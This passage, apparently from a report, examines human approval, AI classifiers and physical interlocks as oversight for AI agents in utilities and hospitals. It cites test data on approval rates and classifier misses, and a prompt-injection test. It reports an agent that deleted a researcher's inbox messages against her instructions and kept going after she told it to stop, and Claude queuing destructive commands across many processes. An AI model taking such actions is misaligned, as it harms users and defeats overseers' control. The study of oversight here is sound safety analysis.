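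People also sometimes trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. At a dam, an operator who refuses a correct proposal to open the gates during a flood could do as much harm as one who accepts a false proposal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. Designers of a control screen therefore make bad approvals more likely if they require only one click to accept an AI's recommendation but a page of explanation to refuse it.

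### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

A law that requires human supervision may do harm if people supervise badly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight. For example, police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

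Green argues that such rules give false assurance. Officials and the public feel safe adopting a flawed system because a person will check it. When it fails, the blame falls on the frontline worker rather than the managers who chose the system. In a control room, that worker would be the operator who clicked "approve".

He also cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. This complicates the EU's AI Act, which expects overseers to be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. Understanding why an AI proposes to open a gate also doesn't help if its logic is sound but the water level reading it relies on is false.

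Much of Green's evidence concerns decisions about people, such as bail and child welfare, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right, if anyone ever does. Physical systems are easier to check because someone can, for example, read a lake's level from a scale. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to operators whose only information comes from the AI.

Green wants public agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to publish evidence that the proposed human oversight works and to obtain public approval. This remedy would suit infrastructure well. A utility could collect such evidence by adding a few false proposals to its drills and counting how many its operators stop.

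### How often people approve an agent's requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of this kind on programmers, in which 1,053 paid testers supervised the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

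An automated check, in which a separate classifier examines each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. People blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both together would therefore have stopped:

(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6 percent

Adding a person to the automated check would have made almost no difference, and 110 dangerous commands would have got past both.

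Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because customers get more done when the agent doesn't interrupt them. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that greater care would have to raise it enormously to match the classifier.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, which alone doesn't prove carelessness because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Users make one decision about a plan, which describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, while individual requests can number in the hundreds and are often technical commands. People seem to review more critically when they have fewer and clearer decisions to make.

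Users supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the same Anthropic research, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users are moving from human in the loop to human on the loop, which may be sensible if they interrupt at the right moments.

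People supervising AI agents don't always review their actions carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request had shown a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems. Supervisors may also not notice their own lapses. In interviews and observations for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with 12 AI users, people could describe having paid less attention but often did not recognise it at the time.

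Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, but Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Seventeen reviewers, or ten minutes

Suppose an agent managing a utility's network takes 2,000 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. The work created in an hour is:

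2,000 × 30 = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

The utility would need 17 people reviewing at all times. That would take about 70 employees working 40 hours a week, compared with the two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont.

Now suppose people review only the 1 percent of actions that are hard to reverse:

20 × 30 = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

One person could do this alongside other work. The 1 percent is realistic for software agents, since 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible in the Anthropic research. The share could be higher at a plant, where closing a valve doesn't undo the flood caused by opening it.

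This is a strong argument for basing approval requirements on an action's consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. But something has to sort the actions first, often another AI model.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such a sorter on 120 software tools. It failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. If it made errors at the same rate on the utility's 2,000 actions, the results for one hour would be:

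20 × 0.14 ≈ 3 dangerous actions with no review

(20 × 0.86) + (1,980 × 0.04) ≈ 96 requests for review

96 × 30 seconds = 48 minutes

The ten minutes of work have become 48, mostly because of harmless actions, and about three dangerous actions an hour still go ahead with no review. The reviewer would reach 50 requests after about half an hour, by which point Anthropic's testers were catching only about one dangerous command in twenty. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so a sorter designed for one plant should do better. But because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, even a small rate of wrongly flagging them can add a lot of review work.

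Yan also ran an experiment with 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data.

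The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment was not designed to show why.

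For a utility, "never" is the most useful of the three settings. Managers could decide in advance that the AI may not change a safety system, so that no tired operator would have to make that decision at night. The rule has to be enforced outside the AI, because the AI may not follow instructions. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

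### The case for letting defensive AI act alone

Attackers no longer wait for human decisions, which is a good argument for letting defences act without them too. Some of the AI-assisted intruders in the FBI's November warning took control in less than three hours. OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping their own agents, and defenders who responded that slowly would be too late to keep such intruders from taking control.

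Automatic responses have already limited damage. In Poland in December 2025, security software stopped data-wiping malware on more than 100 machines without waiting for human approval. Anthropic describes a long session at the company in which its own AI, Claude, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended work on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

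In these successes, the software acted like a relay, blocking a particular program or command and leaving everything else running. The successes do not show how well an AI would choose among many possible responses while an intruder was inside a water plant.

Most AI help for infrastructure defenders is now for preparation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. In June 2026 the company expanded the project from around 50 organisations by adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company plans to prioritise additional infrastructure providers.

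A second programme offers US state, local, tribal and territorial governments a total of up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, with some places for larger bodies such as power and water districts. If each received $100,000, the credits would cover 150 governments. The credits don't pay for an engineer to install the fixes the AI recommends.

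Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This was much faster than working without Claude, so defenders could rehearse more attacks. People can review what the AI finds before anyone changes a real plant, so speed and human control do not conflict here.

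They do conflict during an attack, because a false alarm can itself stop a hospital or a pump. Suppose a mistaken disconnection forces a hospital onto paper records for four hours. In a real attack, disconnecting at once instead of waiting ten minutes for a person would save an average of 40 hours of disruption. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, immediate disconnection is worthwhile when:

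*p* × 40 > (1 − *p*) × 4

*p* > 4 ÷ 44 ≈ 9 percent

The software should act at once even if nine in ten such alarms are false. But if waiting would add only two hours, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent, and the hospital should usually let a person look first. The decision depends more on how much worse the attack gets in those ten minutes than on how dangerous it is.

Counting hours also leaves out the risk to patients. If the hospital's own software disconnects its records by mistake, patients could face some of the same dangers as in a ransomware outage. An attacker who knows how the software reacts might trigger the disconnection.

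Disconnecting one laptop causes so little disruption that software can do it on weak evidence. Another compromise is to make blocks temporary. A defensive agent could cut off a suspicious remote login immediately, with the block ending after 15 minutes unless a person extends it. The operator would review the block after it took effect, and a mistaken block would end even if nobody was watching. The attacker might wait for the block to end, so the system should alert someone to repeated attempts.

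### Replacing people with another AI

If classifiers catch more dangerous commands than people do, a utility might reasonably ask why it needs human reviewers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection.

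Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test that danger. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models when the automated check was on. With a comparable check in OpenAI's coding product, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could practise against the current ones might do better. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, the classifier missed 7 percent of deliberately difficult attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

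A classifier doesn't get tired, but every copy of it has the same blind spots. A careless operator's approval of a bad command affects one plant, but if an attacker finds a bad command that the classifier always allows, it may work at every plant that uses the product.

### Relief valves and hard-wired interlocks

Some protections work without a person or an AI having to make the right decision. In a simple pressure relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure gets too high and pushes it open. The valve has no network connection, so an operator, an AI or an intruder who sends the pump a harmful command cannot also command the valve to stay closed.

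A hard-wired interlock is an electrical circuit that prevents an action unless some condition holds. It might cut power to a pump unless a switch on the outlet valve shows that the valve is open. Bainbridge listed simple hardware interlocks as one way to counteract human error, and they work equally well against an AI's errors.

| Protection | What it responds to | How an intruder on the network could defeat it | Other ways it fails |
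|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | What the operator sees | Falsify the readings | The operator is tired, rushed or too trusting |
| AI classifier | The command and its context | Plant misleading text or take over the software | It misses some dangerous commands |
| Digital protective relay | Current and voltage | Change its settings or disable it | It cuts off a healthy line |
| Hard-wired interlock | The position of a physical switch | Not possible remotely | The switch breaks or staff bypass it |
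| Spring-loaded relief valve | Pressure in the pipe | Not possible remotely | It sticks or is too small |

Engineers have to keep such limits matched to the plant. Suppose a pump can deliver 50 litres a second and the relief valve can release the same amount. The valve can then protect the pipe whatever commands the pump receives. If the utility later installs a pump that delivers 80 litres a second, the valve will release 30 litres a second too little when the outlet is blocked, although the control screen may look the same as before.

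Limits also protect only against dangers that someone foresaw. A relief valve prevents a burst pipe but not excess chlorine in the water. It also cannot keep a service running. The intruders who stopped pumps in Minnesota would not have exceeded any pressure limit. A person, however, can recognise an unexpected problem and improvise.

This suggests that a plant using AI should rely on hard-wired limits to prevent the worst physical outcomes and on narrow automatic protection to handle events that develop in seconds. People can then concentrate on the few decisions that are hard to reverse and slow enough to think about. For each one, they should have a measurement that doesn't depend on the AI.

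Hospitals have fewer engineered limits to fall back on, because nothing like a relief valve acts automatically when a patient's allergy record disappears. The nearest equivalent is a backup that staff physically disconnect from the network, so an intruder cannot encrypt or erase it remotely. The backup shortens the outage, but nurses still have to work without the records until someone restores them.
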